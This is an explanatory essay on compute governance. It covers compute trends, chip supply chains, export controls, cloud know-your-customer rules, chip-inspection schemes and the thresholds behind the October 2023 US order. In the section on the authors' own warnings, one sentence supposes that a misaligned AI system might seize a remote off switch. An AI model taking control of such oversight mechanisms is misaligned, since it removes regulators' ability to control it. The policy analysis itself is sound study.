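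If a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, the June 2026 date would move only to November 2026, and if it did so every two years, to May 2027. Chip supply would also limit the trend. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year, and found that by December 2025 a single model on the trend would need all the chips in all data centers for three years. Even if their estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year, because demand doubles every few months and ten times the supply would cover only about three more doublings.

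Splitting a model across chips creates an engineering problem, because the chips lose time passing results to each other. One copy of Megatron-Turing, a model with 530 billion parameters, took up 280 GPUs.

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) had already argued that growth at this pace would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser expected growth in compute to slow rather than stop, and thought that progress would depend more on better algorithms and hardware. They therefore recommended that policymakers prioritize training and attracting researchers, with more visas for AI specialists, over simply trying to outspend rivals on compute. CSET published this advice less than two years after Buchanan's essay for *Foreign Affairs* had named computing power as the secret to technological dominance.

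They were right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, and the trend had probably broken before they wrote. When GPT-3 came out, the trend projected a model trained with 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days, but GPT-3 took 3,640. By the end of 2021 the projection was more than a million, while Gopher, which DeepMind announced that December, took about 6,700. The trend also projected that a training run would cost a year's worth of US economic output by June 2026, which has now passed without anyone spending that much.

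Compute kept growing quickly after it left that trend. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for large models doubled every 9.9 months, much faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI, a research group that includes Sevilla, acknowledged in *Projecting compute trends* that even this pace cannot last for many years. Developers have outpaced Moore's law by increasing their budgets. Once budgets can grow only as fast as the economy, most of the extra compute has to come from better chips, so Epoch AI expected the doubling time to become much longer.

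The slowdown that Lohn and Musser expected first appeared as a lower growth rate, but training runs kept getting larger. Officials writing the October 2023 order thought runs 300 times the size of GPT-3's were likely enough to need a reporting rule. CNAS later projected that, even with limits on cost and hardware, compute would grow well beyond its GPT-4 baseline without any fundamental breakthrough in chip manufacturing or design, but it expected rising costs to leave perhaps only a handful of developers at the frontier.

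The calculations in the CSET brief also support the scarcity claim more than its recommendations suggest. If developers of the largest models run out of money or chips while more compute would still improve the models, compute is what limits them. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes this position and compares compute with oil and steel. The essay describes its opponents as seeing compute either as no more important than talent or data, or as a global commodity too abundant to control.

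### What AI researchers said was holding them back

To find out whether compute drives AI progress, CSET surveyed researchers. Musser and four colleagues published the results in *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues described the method more fully in a conference paper, *Resource Democratization* (2024).

The team listed 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. The main survey, sent in June 2022, drew 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2 percent of the people on the list. Of those who completed it, 67 percent worked in universities, 29 percent in industry and 3 percent in government.

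Respondents said how important different inputs had been to the project they considered their most significant contribution. They also said what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget for their current project doubled.

| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority for a doubled budget | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

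Researchers reported rejecting or abandoning projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised projects in the previous two years because they didn't have enough compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours, though Gelles and colleagues noted that the academics may have used cheaper, slower chips.

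Asked about the past decade, 59 percent of the respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress, a larger share than for any other factor. For the next decade, the share fell to 40 percent for compute and rose from 31 to 53 percent for better algorithms.

These answers are a limited test of scarcity because people choose projects they have the means to do, so someone with few chips may never start work that needs more. One respondent wanted more compute but deliberately chose projects that didn't depend on it. That person would not report many abandoned projects, even though the supply of compute had shaped their whole research program. Gelles and colleagues found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about not having enough, and the heaviest users in universities worried most of all.

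The results are also weak evidence about the few companies that train the largest models. Musser addressed this in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, an op-ed for The Hill. Most graphs of rising compute came from one database of notable models, he wrote, and about three quarters of its 25 most recent entries with compute figures were language models. Far fewer than three quarters of AI researchers work on language models. He thought the graphs described one expensive part of the field, which policymakers were treating as the whole.

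CSET concluded from the survey that compute could not be an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress, because restricting or subsidizing it would affect some kinds of research much more than others. Gelles and colleagues agreed that compute was limiting progress on large general-purpose models, but said that this affected only a small minority of researchers. That minority, however, was training the models that the October 2023 order was about.

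## Why was compute thought easier to govern than data or algorithms?

A government can count chips and stop a shipment of them, but it can do very little about an algorithm once its inventors have published it. Analysts who wanted to govern AI through compute relied on this difference more than on any ranking of the inputs by importance, and most accepted that data and talent mattered too.

The best-known version of the argument is that large-scale compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that it comes from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues published this list in February 2024, three and a half months after Biden signed his order, so the order's drafters can't have taken it from them. Most of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI or a university, and none listed a US national-security think tank as an affiliation. A month later,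 three of them made the case more briefly in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), which gave feasibility as the reason compute deserved particular attention.

### What analysts had argued before the order

The arguments in the list had been made separately before. Hwang wrote in 2018 that hardware would be easier to monitor and control than software or data, which covers detection and exclusion. Researchers who charted the growth of training runs chose to track compute partly because they could measure it. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann added the supply chain argument in April 2020, in CSET's *AI Chips*.

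Khan and Mann judged that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for export controls, which left hardware. But a control on AI chips only works if developers can't do the same job with ordinary ones, so much of the report compares AI chips with their substitutes. AI chips do many calculations at once, use less precise numbers that need fewer transistors (the tiny switches in chips), and keep data close to where the arithmetic happens. Khan and Mann found them tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient at AI work than general-purpose processors, and calculated that a thousandfold gain equaled 26 years of ordinary improvement in those processors. Older AI chips were also a poor substitute, because their electricity costs made the same work at least ten times as expensive.

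They also wrote that training a leading system could cost $100 million. That was high for 2020, since Lohn and Musser later estimated that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. With a tenfold penalty, GPT-3 would have cost $46 million, which a large government could easily have paid. The same penalty is much harder to pay on a run that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so this part of the argument gets stronger as training runs grow.

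What the 2024 paper added was a comparison across all the inputs. Sastry and colleagues rated each one, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | high | low | low | medium | low |
| Excludability | high | medium | medium | medium | medium |
| Quantifiability | high | medium | medium | low | low |
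| Supply chain concentration | high | low | medium | medium | high |

These ratings are judgments, not measurements. Data and algorithms get a "medium" for excludability because their owners can keep them secret until they publish them. Leading AI companies have become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, released far less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. The contrast with compute is therefore weaker for the newest methods than for published ones.

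### Finding a large cluster

AI clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One Nvidia system with eight H100 chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, equivalent to 2,500 of these systems, which would draw about 25.5 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and the owners need permits and an agreed power supply. About 140 data centers exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023, according to one estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite.

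Data and algorithms leave no such trace. The text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 would fit on a portable hard drive.

Training runs have also become more visible as they have grown, though not in proportion to the compute they use. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40 percent of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 33 percent to training for longer and 27 percent to better chips. Adding chips makes a cluster larger and increases its power use, but running the same cluster for longer changes nothing visible to a satellite.

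The main difficulty is that most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware, and a satellite image doesn't show what the machines inside are calculating. Even a building full of AI chips is probably not being used to train a frontier model. Amazon estimated that 90 percent of its machine-learning work was inference, and Nvidia's estimate was 80 to 90 percent. Someone could also put a data center underground, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer by early 2024.

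Sastry and colleagues respond that governments should combine outside observation with reports from the companies that own and rent out the machines. That is a good answer for companies under a government's own laws, but a much weaker one for a rival's companies, which have no duty to report to that government.

### Keeping people away from chips

Economists call a good excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Chips are rivalrous because nobody else can use the capacity that one company's training run occupies, and excludable because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or cut its network connection. Hackers may break in, but the owner can cut off their access after noticing.

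Data and algorithms are information, which is harder to control than hardware. Once someone has downloaded a paper, deleting the original doesn't remove the copy, and further copies cost almost nothing to make. Governments can restrict information through patents, contracts and criminal law, but these work badly across borders. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

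Rented cloud computing makes compute harder to govern. Most AI developers rent their computing power, so the person using a chip often isn't the person holding it. A company that can't legally buy advanced chips may be able to use the same chips over the internet, in a data center in another country. The US chip controls on China described in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* did not stop Chinese companies from training models on rented machines inside or outside China.

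Proponents argued that a government can stop a chip rental more easily than it can take back chips that have been sold, because the cloud provider keeps the chips and can cut off a customer at any time. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies apply know-your-customer rules, which would require them to identify large customers and check what they are buying. Providers already know how many chip-hours a customer uses, on which chips, and how those chips are connected, so they could do this without reading the customer's data.

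Few customers would be large enough to matter. Sastry and colleagues wrote that 10^26 operations, the threshold in the order, would cost at least $100 million to rent. Their own assumptions give a much higher figure. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, and they assumed that it achieves 30 percent of this and rents for $5.60 an hour:

10^26 ÷ (0.3 × 990 × 10^12) ≈ 3.4 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 94 million chip-hours

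94 million × $5.60 ≈ $520 million

The $100 million figure matches a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, their estimate for GPT-4. The mistake makes their conclusion safer, since no individual or university laboratory would spend close to either sum. A harder problem is that cloud companies earn money from every customer they accept, and customers who want privacy may move to the provider or country that checks least. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted governments to make the rules and cloud companies only to carry them out.

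Smuggling is a more direct way around a ban. Chips are small and valuable, and unlike uranium, they give off no radiation for inspectors to detect at a port. Buyers can also hide who they are. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP on sales of chip-making machines to China, found that Chinese companies disguised their identities to keep buying American technology.

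A proposed international registry, not yet built when Sastry and colleagues described it, would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record its owner from then on. Until one exists, the best protection against smuggling is the amount of hardware and power needed to train a large model. At the speeds above, 20,000 H100s would take about 195 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a smuggler would have to move thousands of chips, with the networking equipment to link them, and find 25 megawatts of power. A much smaller shipment would be enough to run a model that someone else had trained.

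A trained model is a file that a thief or a user can copy, which limits excludability in a way that better border checks can't fix. After Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 Chat, researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to remove its safety training. Sastry and colleagues took this as a reason to regulate development as well as use, since training requires thousands of chips in one place.

### Counting chips

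Chips can be counted, and they have published specifications for speed, memory and how fast they exchange data with other chips. A regulator who knows what is in a cluster can work out the most computation it could perform in a given time. At 30 percent of peak speed, 20,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 4.6 × 10^25 operations. If the cluster ran at that speed and its owner reported a model trained with 10^26 operations in that time, the regulator would know that other machines had been used or that the report was wrong.

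There is no similar calculation for talent. Measures such as citation counts favor older researchers and certain fields, and governments have good reasons not to monitor what scientists think or whom they work with. Data are easier to count, but two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in quality.

Counting chips is harder if consumer chips can do the same work. Gaming graphics cards perform the same kind of arithmetic as data-center chips, but a count of data-center chips leaves them out, and the US export controls of October 2022 included exceptions for consumer models. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that no basic engineering barrier prevents someone from linking many gaming cards together to train a model. Training would be slower, but perhaps not slow enough to deter a determined buyer.

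Proponents of compute governance argued that a regulator could cover nearly all the frontier training of the day and leave ordinary computers alone. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so splitting a run across many scattered machines was not technically feasible at the time. Data-center AI chips also made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. Proponents warned that both facts could change.

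### From design software to the data center

The fourth property makes the other three more useful, since it is easier to register or withhold chips when few companies make them. Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, described an industry in which making one chip can take more than 1,000 steps and 70 border crossings. They estimated how much each stage contributed to the industry's total value in 2019 and which countries' companies did the work:

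| Stage | Share of total value (%) | US companies (%) | Chinese companies (%) | Largest share outside these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 1.5 | 96 | under 1 | Japan, 3% |
| Licensed design blocks | 0.9 | 52 | 2 | Europe, 43% |
| Wafers | 2.5 | 0 | 4 | Japan, 56% |
| Fabrication machines | 14.9 | 44 | 1 | Japan, 29% |
| Chip design | 29.8 | 47 | 5 | South Korea, 19% |
| Fabrication | 38.4 | 33 | 7 | South Korea, 22% |
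| Assembly and testing machines | 2.4 | 23 | 9 | Japan, 44% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6 | 28 | 14 | Taiwan, 29% |

When each stage is weighted by its value, the United States accounts for 39 percent of the chip industry, its allies and partners in Europe and East Asia for 53 percent, and China for 6 percent. A small share of the value can still give a country a great deal of leverage. Design software is only 1.5 percent of the industry, but nobody can lay out a modern chip without it. The fabrication row covers every kind of chip, including memory and old designs, so it makes the industry look more spread out than it is for the most advanced chips.

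The path of a single advanced AI chip shows how few companies are involved:

1. A company such as Nvidia decides what the chip should do. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. Its engineers need software to arrange billions of transistors and check that they will work together. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, all based in the United States, led this market in 2019. Chip factories give the leading software companies early access to details of new manufacturing processes, which is one reason that Chinese competitors have struggled to catch up.
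2. A supplier such as Shin-Etsu or SUMCO, both Japanese, makes the wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory forms dozens of chips at a time.
3. A lithography machine prints the circuit. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and the machine shines light onto it through a plate carrying the circuit pattern. Other tools then carve the pattern into the layer below. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the generation before, so they can draw finer lines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Each has about 100,000 parts.
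4. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers, using machines from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In 2019 three companies controlled virtually all the factories able to make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Intel mostly made its own designs. Among factories that take outside orders, TSMC had about 90 percent of the most advanced production in 2020 and Samsung had the rest.
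5. A packaging company cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and puts each one in a protective case. This is the least concentrated stage and the easiest to enter. ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States were the largest independent companies, and China's packaging industry was second only to Taiwan's.
6. The chip goes into a data center. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market for renting computing power.

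Sastry and colleagues compared the concentration of the AI chip supply chain with that of nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making an AI chip have only one. New suppliers also take a long time to appear. EUV lithography machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

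But concentration doesn't give any one government control. The table lists each company under the country of its headquarters, but many American companies do a lot of their work abroad, including in China. Washington also needs the Dutch government to restrict ASML and has to consider the interests of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

Most of these percentages date from 2019 to 2023, and newer evidence shows the direction of change more than it updates the figures. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* still put American companies' share of design software at 96 percent, using data from around 2021, and the Observatory's staff expected no dramatic changes from an update. In 2025, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described the United States as still dominant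 in chip design and design software, but with a slowly declining market share as China and others improved their own design industries. The House committee found that the Netherlands was still blocking EUV machines from going to China, while ASML and other toolmakers kept selling China large quantities of slightly older equipment.

This older equipment matters because it can make quite advanced chips. Khan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that without EUV machines China couldn't build factories more advanced than the 7-nanometer generation (a label that no longer matches the size of anything on the chip). China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was then at 14 nanometers, with 0.2 percent of the world's capacity at that level or better. By 2023 a Chinese factory was making 7-nanometer chips for Huawei phones, reaching the limit Khan and colleagues had thought China would face without EUV.

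Restricting chips also gives the excluded country a reason to build its own supply chain, a worry Buchanan raised in 2020. Some analysts reply that China was trying to build one long before the 2022 controls. If it succeeds, fewer of the world's AI chips will pass through factories that the United States and its allies can influence, and concentration will no longer support the other three properties.

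### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues described three things governments could do with compute but did not recommend any particular policy. The 19 authors disagreed about which of the ideas, if any, were desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is building which AI systems. A regulator can start with public information about data centers, then require reports from developers and cloud companies. The paper also discusses checking which computations a customer is running without revealing their contents, a method that still needed research in 2024.

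They used "allocation" to mean influencing who gets compute and for what purpose. Government programs in the United States and Britain already offer compute to university researchers, who can't afford what large companies buy. More ambitiously, several countries could pool their chips in one joint AI project. Governments could also try to speed up or slow down AI progress as a whole by providing more or less compute.

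Enforcement is the most speculative of the three. A government can already fine a company or cut off its chips, but Sastry and colleagues also discussed building rules into the hardware:

- Chips could have full-speed connections only to a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could join thousands of them into a training cluster. Gamers would lose nothing, because games don't need large numbers of linked chips.
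- A separate processor on the chip could hold a digital license that a regulator renews from time to time. If the license expired, the chip would slow down or stop.
- A very large training run could require digital signatures from several parties before it started. Nuclear weapons already have locks that need more than one authorized person.

The first of these wouldn't stop a small cluster from training a model for longer, and the other two would need security that nobody had yet demonstrated. The paper presents them as research directions.

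### The authors' own warnings

Sastry and colleagues listed many ways governing compute could go wrong, and several of them come from the features that make compute attractive to regulators.

Governing compute can threaten privacy. People use computers in almost every part of life, so monitoring computation could reveal what they write, read or buy. Cloud customers also want assurance that providers aren't looking at their work. Some analysts thought the risk was small if rules covered only companies buying huge amounts of AI compute, and much larger if governments extended them to everyone.

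Collecting compute figures also creates a risk of leaks. Companies increasingly keep secret how much compute they use for their models, because competitors and foreign governments could use the figure to estimate the cost of building something similar. A regulator that collects these figures for every frontier company gives spies a single target. Data-center operators also worry about leaks of the location and layout of their buildings.

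Compute governance also raised concerns about concentrated power. Officials who decide who gets compute could use that power against critics or to favor friends, and large companies could lobby for rules that keep out smaller ones. Hackers, or even a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend), might gain control of a remote off switch. Requiring several parties to approve a training run would stop any one of them from acting alone, but it would also let each of them block useful work.

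To limit these dangers they proposed five safeguards:

- leave small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips out of the rules;
- use technology that lets regulators check compliance without seeing private data;
- control compute in advance only where the possible harm is too great to deal with afterward;
- review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year;
- write protections such as judicial review and whistleblower rights into law.

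Leaving ordinary chips out of the rules protects privacy, but as algorithms and hardware improve, people will be able to do more with those chips, including some dangerous things. Sastry and colleagues accepted this drawback. They argued that society should build defenses against what smaller machines will be able to do later, during the period when only large, regulated clusters can produce the most capable systems.

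## How did the argument move from chips for rivals to oversight of developers at home?

Governments can use compute in two ways. They can deny it to a rival state by stopping companies from selling chips there. They can also use it for visibility into what developers in their own country are training, because a large training run needs a large amount of compute. The reason to deny chips is that the buyer is seen as dangerous, and Washington had no objection to American companies training models on the same chips. The government has no quarrel with the companies it would monitor at home, so the reason to monitor them has to be that the models themselves are dangerous.

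In 2020 Khan and Mann judged that hardware was the only input to AI that export controls could usefully target, and Buchanan suggested restricting some processors or the machines that make them. The Commerce Department restricted both in October 2022. According to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), its reasons included the fear that China would use the chips to develop weapons against the United States or to abuse human rights. In a June 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim pointed out that the controls targeted the chips that data centers use to train AI, not the chips in tanks and rockets, which are closer to those in a washing machine. The department only had to describe the restricted chips and stop their sale, without knowing what any Chinese company was training.

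### Voluntary accounts and public information

The idea of using compute to oversee developers is about as old as the argument about chips for rivals. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) came out in April 2020, the same month as Khan and Mann's report, and looked for ways that AI companies could prove their claims about themselves to outsiders. Khan was one of its 59 authors, so he was working on both uses of compute at once. Three others were from CSET, two from CNAS and one from RAND, but Brundage worked at OpenAI and Avin at Cambridge. According to the report, being listed as an author did not mean endorsing all of it. Ten of its authors later helped write the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues.

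Some developers already published the amount of compute behind their models, but they counted it in different ways. They used different numerical precisions and hardware, and some started from a pretrained model. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one laboratory account in great detail for the compute used in a single project and report whether others could do the same. An auditor could then compare that total with the laboratory's computing power and, if the laboratory had much more than the project used, ask how it had used the rest.

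The report set no threshold and advised against requiring every developer to report in full. It also left open who should see the figures, since companies have trade secrets and government laboratories have security concerns. Cloud companies already checked some customers' identities, and Brundage and colleagues thought the companies could extend these checks to cover misuse of AI. The report treated compute as a way to check whether a developer was telling the truth, which did not require compute to be a sign of danger.

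In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic argued that governments should track both the effects of AI systems already in use and the progress of research on new ones. One of their examples of how to test existing systems was a 2019 US government study of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups.

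Compute had a smaller part in the proposal. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that for some systems, such as language models, the compute used in development was directly related to the potential for both benefit and harm. They argued that governments that monitored where developers were using large amounts of compute would learn early who was likely to build very capable systems. They did not set a threshold for what counted as a large amount. Their evidence for the relationship was the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which measured how well models predict text but did not measure harm.

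They also expected governments to work mostly from public information, such as estimates of compute based on published papers. They added in a footnote that governments would not seek more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer has. Relying on public information was reasonable in 2021, a year after OpenAI had published detailed information about GPT-3's size and training data. It became much harder when leading companies stopped publishing such details, and later proposals called for companies to submit reports.

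*Compute governance and conclusions* (Heim, 2021) came out that October as the third part of a series, *Transformative AI and Compute*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. Heim did the work in a Stanford program, with one mentor from CSET and one from the company Fathom Radiant, and described it as exploratory. He thought compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, partly because it takes up physical space. He also suggested restricting the compute available to developers who did not share safety goals. This would again deny access to compute, but based on how a developer behaves instead of which country it is in.

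### Inspecting the chips

By March 2023, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard had worked out how a government might check the reports it received. His scheme has four parts:

1. Software built into each AI chip saves a digital fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory at random times.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings, that would allow someone to reproduce those parameters.
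3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and check them against the developer's records.
4. Countries that make chips track who owns them, so that nobody can train a model on hidden ones.

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip, because a large run uses many of them. If an illegal run has left fingerprints on a share *q* of the chips, the chance that *n* random inspections all miss it is

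(1 − *q*)^*n*.

An owner with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would need about 3.8 percent of their capacity for a month to exceed the legal limit by 9.9 × 10^24 operations. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95 percent of the chips involved would hold at least one by the end of the month, so *q*, the share of all the owner's chips holding one from the run, is about 3.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of catching the run, 0.964^*n* must fall to 0.1, which takes about 63 inspections a month, or 756 a year, close to Shavit's figure of 771.

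The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the size of the training run. With the same 100,000 chips, Shavit's scheme needs 60 inspections a year to catch an excess of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but about 24,300 to catch an excess the size of GPT-3's training run. Shavit estimates that searching the whole world for a run of about 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021. The amount of inspection required is therefore a reason to set a high limit, whether or not smaller models are safe.

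Shavit left the limit as a variable in his equations. He wrote that scaling laws could not yet reliably predict what a model would be able to do, and that researchers still needed a principled way to choose a number. Owners also already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his scheme needs.

He designed the scheme for regulators checking companies at home and for countries checking each other, and he thought it could make it less necessary to deny chips to rivals. A government that can't tell harmful training from harmless training may block both, and he saw signs of this in the October 2022 controls. If the United States and China agreed on permitted uses and could verify them, Washington might be able to relax the controls.

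### Licenses for the largest models

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also used the comparison with nuclear inspection. They proposed an international authority that could inspect projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, but they did not give a number for the threshold. They wanted to exempt smaller projects from this kind of regulation.

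The most detailed case for domestic rules came in July. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They gave three reasons for regulating them:

- A model may develop dangerous abilities that nobody expected.
- Developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a model once it is in use.
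- Copies of a model can spread quickly.

All three are about the model and apply to an American company as much as to a Chinese one. The paper proposed that developers register with regulators and report to them, and it considered licenses for releasing a model and possibly for training one. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Whittlestone, Brundage, Shavit and Tim Fist of CNAS. Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

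For rules to apply during development, a regulator has to decide which models they cover before anyone knows what those models can do. Anderljung and colleagues considered two tests. The regulator could set a compute threshold, which is simple, objective and possible to check in advance, and tends to pick out developers who can afford to comply. Or it could cover only models that are likely to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe. But a better algorithm can make a new model more capable than an old one with similar size and data, and a regulator might not be able to tell.

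The version of the paper dated 7 November 2023, a week after Biden signed the order, gives 10^26 operations as an example of a compute threshold. It makes no definite recommendation and treats none of the options as fully satisfactory. It describes the threshold both as a level above which a foundation model is potentially dangerous and as a level below which models could be exempt. The exemption is easier to defend because it only requires that smaller models be very unlikely to be dangerous.

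On 20 July 2023, three CNAS researchers answered a White House request for ideas on national AI priorities. Their *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) proposed that the government track data centers capable of training frontier models efficiently and make them meet security standards. Cloud companies would check customers who used large amounts of compute. Congress would set up a regulator to license the release of frontier models and ideally their development too. The researchers thought the simplest development license would apply to any training run above a set amount of compute. The response gives the researchers' own views, since CNAS takes no institutional positions.

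A January 2021 executive order had already called for identity checks on cloud customers to keep hackers off American computers. Fist and colleagues proposed a narrower version that would affect far less than 1 percent of cloud users.

Their threshold took its unit from the chip controls. A note put a line for the next generation of models at around 10^27 "bit operations", using the Commerce Department's definition of an operation for exports. That definition takes account of the length of the numbers, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16. For a model trained entirely with 16-bit numbers, the line is

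10^27 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations.

The note estimated that training such a model would cost around $100 million, so the rule would affect only a handful of developers.

Fist also wrote about regulation with Helen Toner, who co-wrote the 2020 report while at CSET. CSET published their article, *Regulating the AI Frontier: Design Choices and Constraints*, on 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed the order. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites the article and the paper by Anderljung and colleagues as overviews of the requirements regulators could place on frontier developers.

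### Checking the customers of cloud companies

Also in October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) combined denial and visibility in one scheme. Janet Egan was at the Harvard Kennedy School and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper began with the gap that cloud rental had left in the export controls. A bill in Congress would have banned Chinese companies' remote use of the controlled chips. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because American cloud companies could lose customers while China built its own computing capacity or rented it elsewhere.

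They preferred to copy the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. A cloud company would identify each customer above a compute threshold, find out who owned it, ask what the computing was for and keep records. It would report high-risk customers to the government. These could include companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that face US export restrictions, companies with strong links to a country of concern, and customers based anywhere that asked for far more compute than leading models normally need.

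Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they could use a customer's bills to calculate how many operations it had run and start the checks before it reached the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2 and reviewing it regularly. They expected it to cover only a handful of models.

The banking rules have been both evaded and ignored. Banks have to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid a report. A developer could split a training run between accounts or cloud companies in the same way. Many banks ignored the reporting rules until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

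A larger gap is that the scheme does not cover developers that train models on their own hardware, and Egan and Heim left open whether it should later include them. Excluding them matters little for enforcing the chip controls, because a Chinese company that uses American machines remotely is always some provider's customer. But it seriously limits what the government can see of AI development at home, since a company such as Google can train a frontier model without renting hardware.

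By October 2023 there were three numerical suggestions, which differed by a factor of about five:

| Proposal | Line suggested | Approximate operations | Multiple of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fist and colleagues | 10^27 bit operations | 6 × 10^25 (if 16-bit) | 200 |
| Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26 operations, as an example | 10^26 | 320 |
| Egan and Heim | compute used for GPT-4 or Claude 2 | 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4, as Sastry and colleagues estimate it) | 60 |

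Fist, Egan and their co-authors chose thresholds that would include only a few leading developers, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted to spare small companies and universities. That is a sensible way to limit the burden of a rule, but none of these thresholds was based on a measurement of danger, so they don't show where models become dangerous.

### What visibility had to show

Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. These properties made it attractive both for denying chips to rivals and for monitoring AI development, but the two policies depend on different properties. Export controls require chips to be excludable, meaning that access to them can be blocked. A reporting rule doesn't, because a company with all the chips it wants can still file a report. It does require that the compute used in training can be measured and that the amount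 is some indication of danger.

Analysts who wrote about competition with China had not needed to show that last point, only that more compute would make a rival stronger. If China's army used a large model to plan its supply routes, that could be a reason to withhold chips, even though an American delivery company could use the same model without raising concern. The case for visibility therefore needed new evidence.

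Proponents reasoned that more training compute usually makes a model more capable, and that more capable models are more likely to be dangerous. By 2023, scaling experiments had provided good evidence for the first claim, but the second was mostly a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model so far appeared to have the severe dangers they were worried about. Nobody could therefore check whether dangerous general models had used more compute than harmless ones.

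Some of the warning signs came from systems that a compute threshold would miss. In an experiment that both Fist's and Anderljung's papers cite, researchers changed a drug-discovery program's goal to finding poisons. It found more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The program was a specialized tool, not a huge general model. The other examples in the CNAS response, such as GPT-4 helping to plan chemical syntheses, also involved existing systems, which fell below a threshold meant for the next generation.

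Proponents addressed this in different ways. Fist and colleagues presented the examples as signs of what larger models might do. Anderljung and colleagues left out specialized tools because they thought these needed more targeted rules. Egan and Heim accepted that their scheme would miss some dangerous small models, because covering every model would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful.

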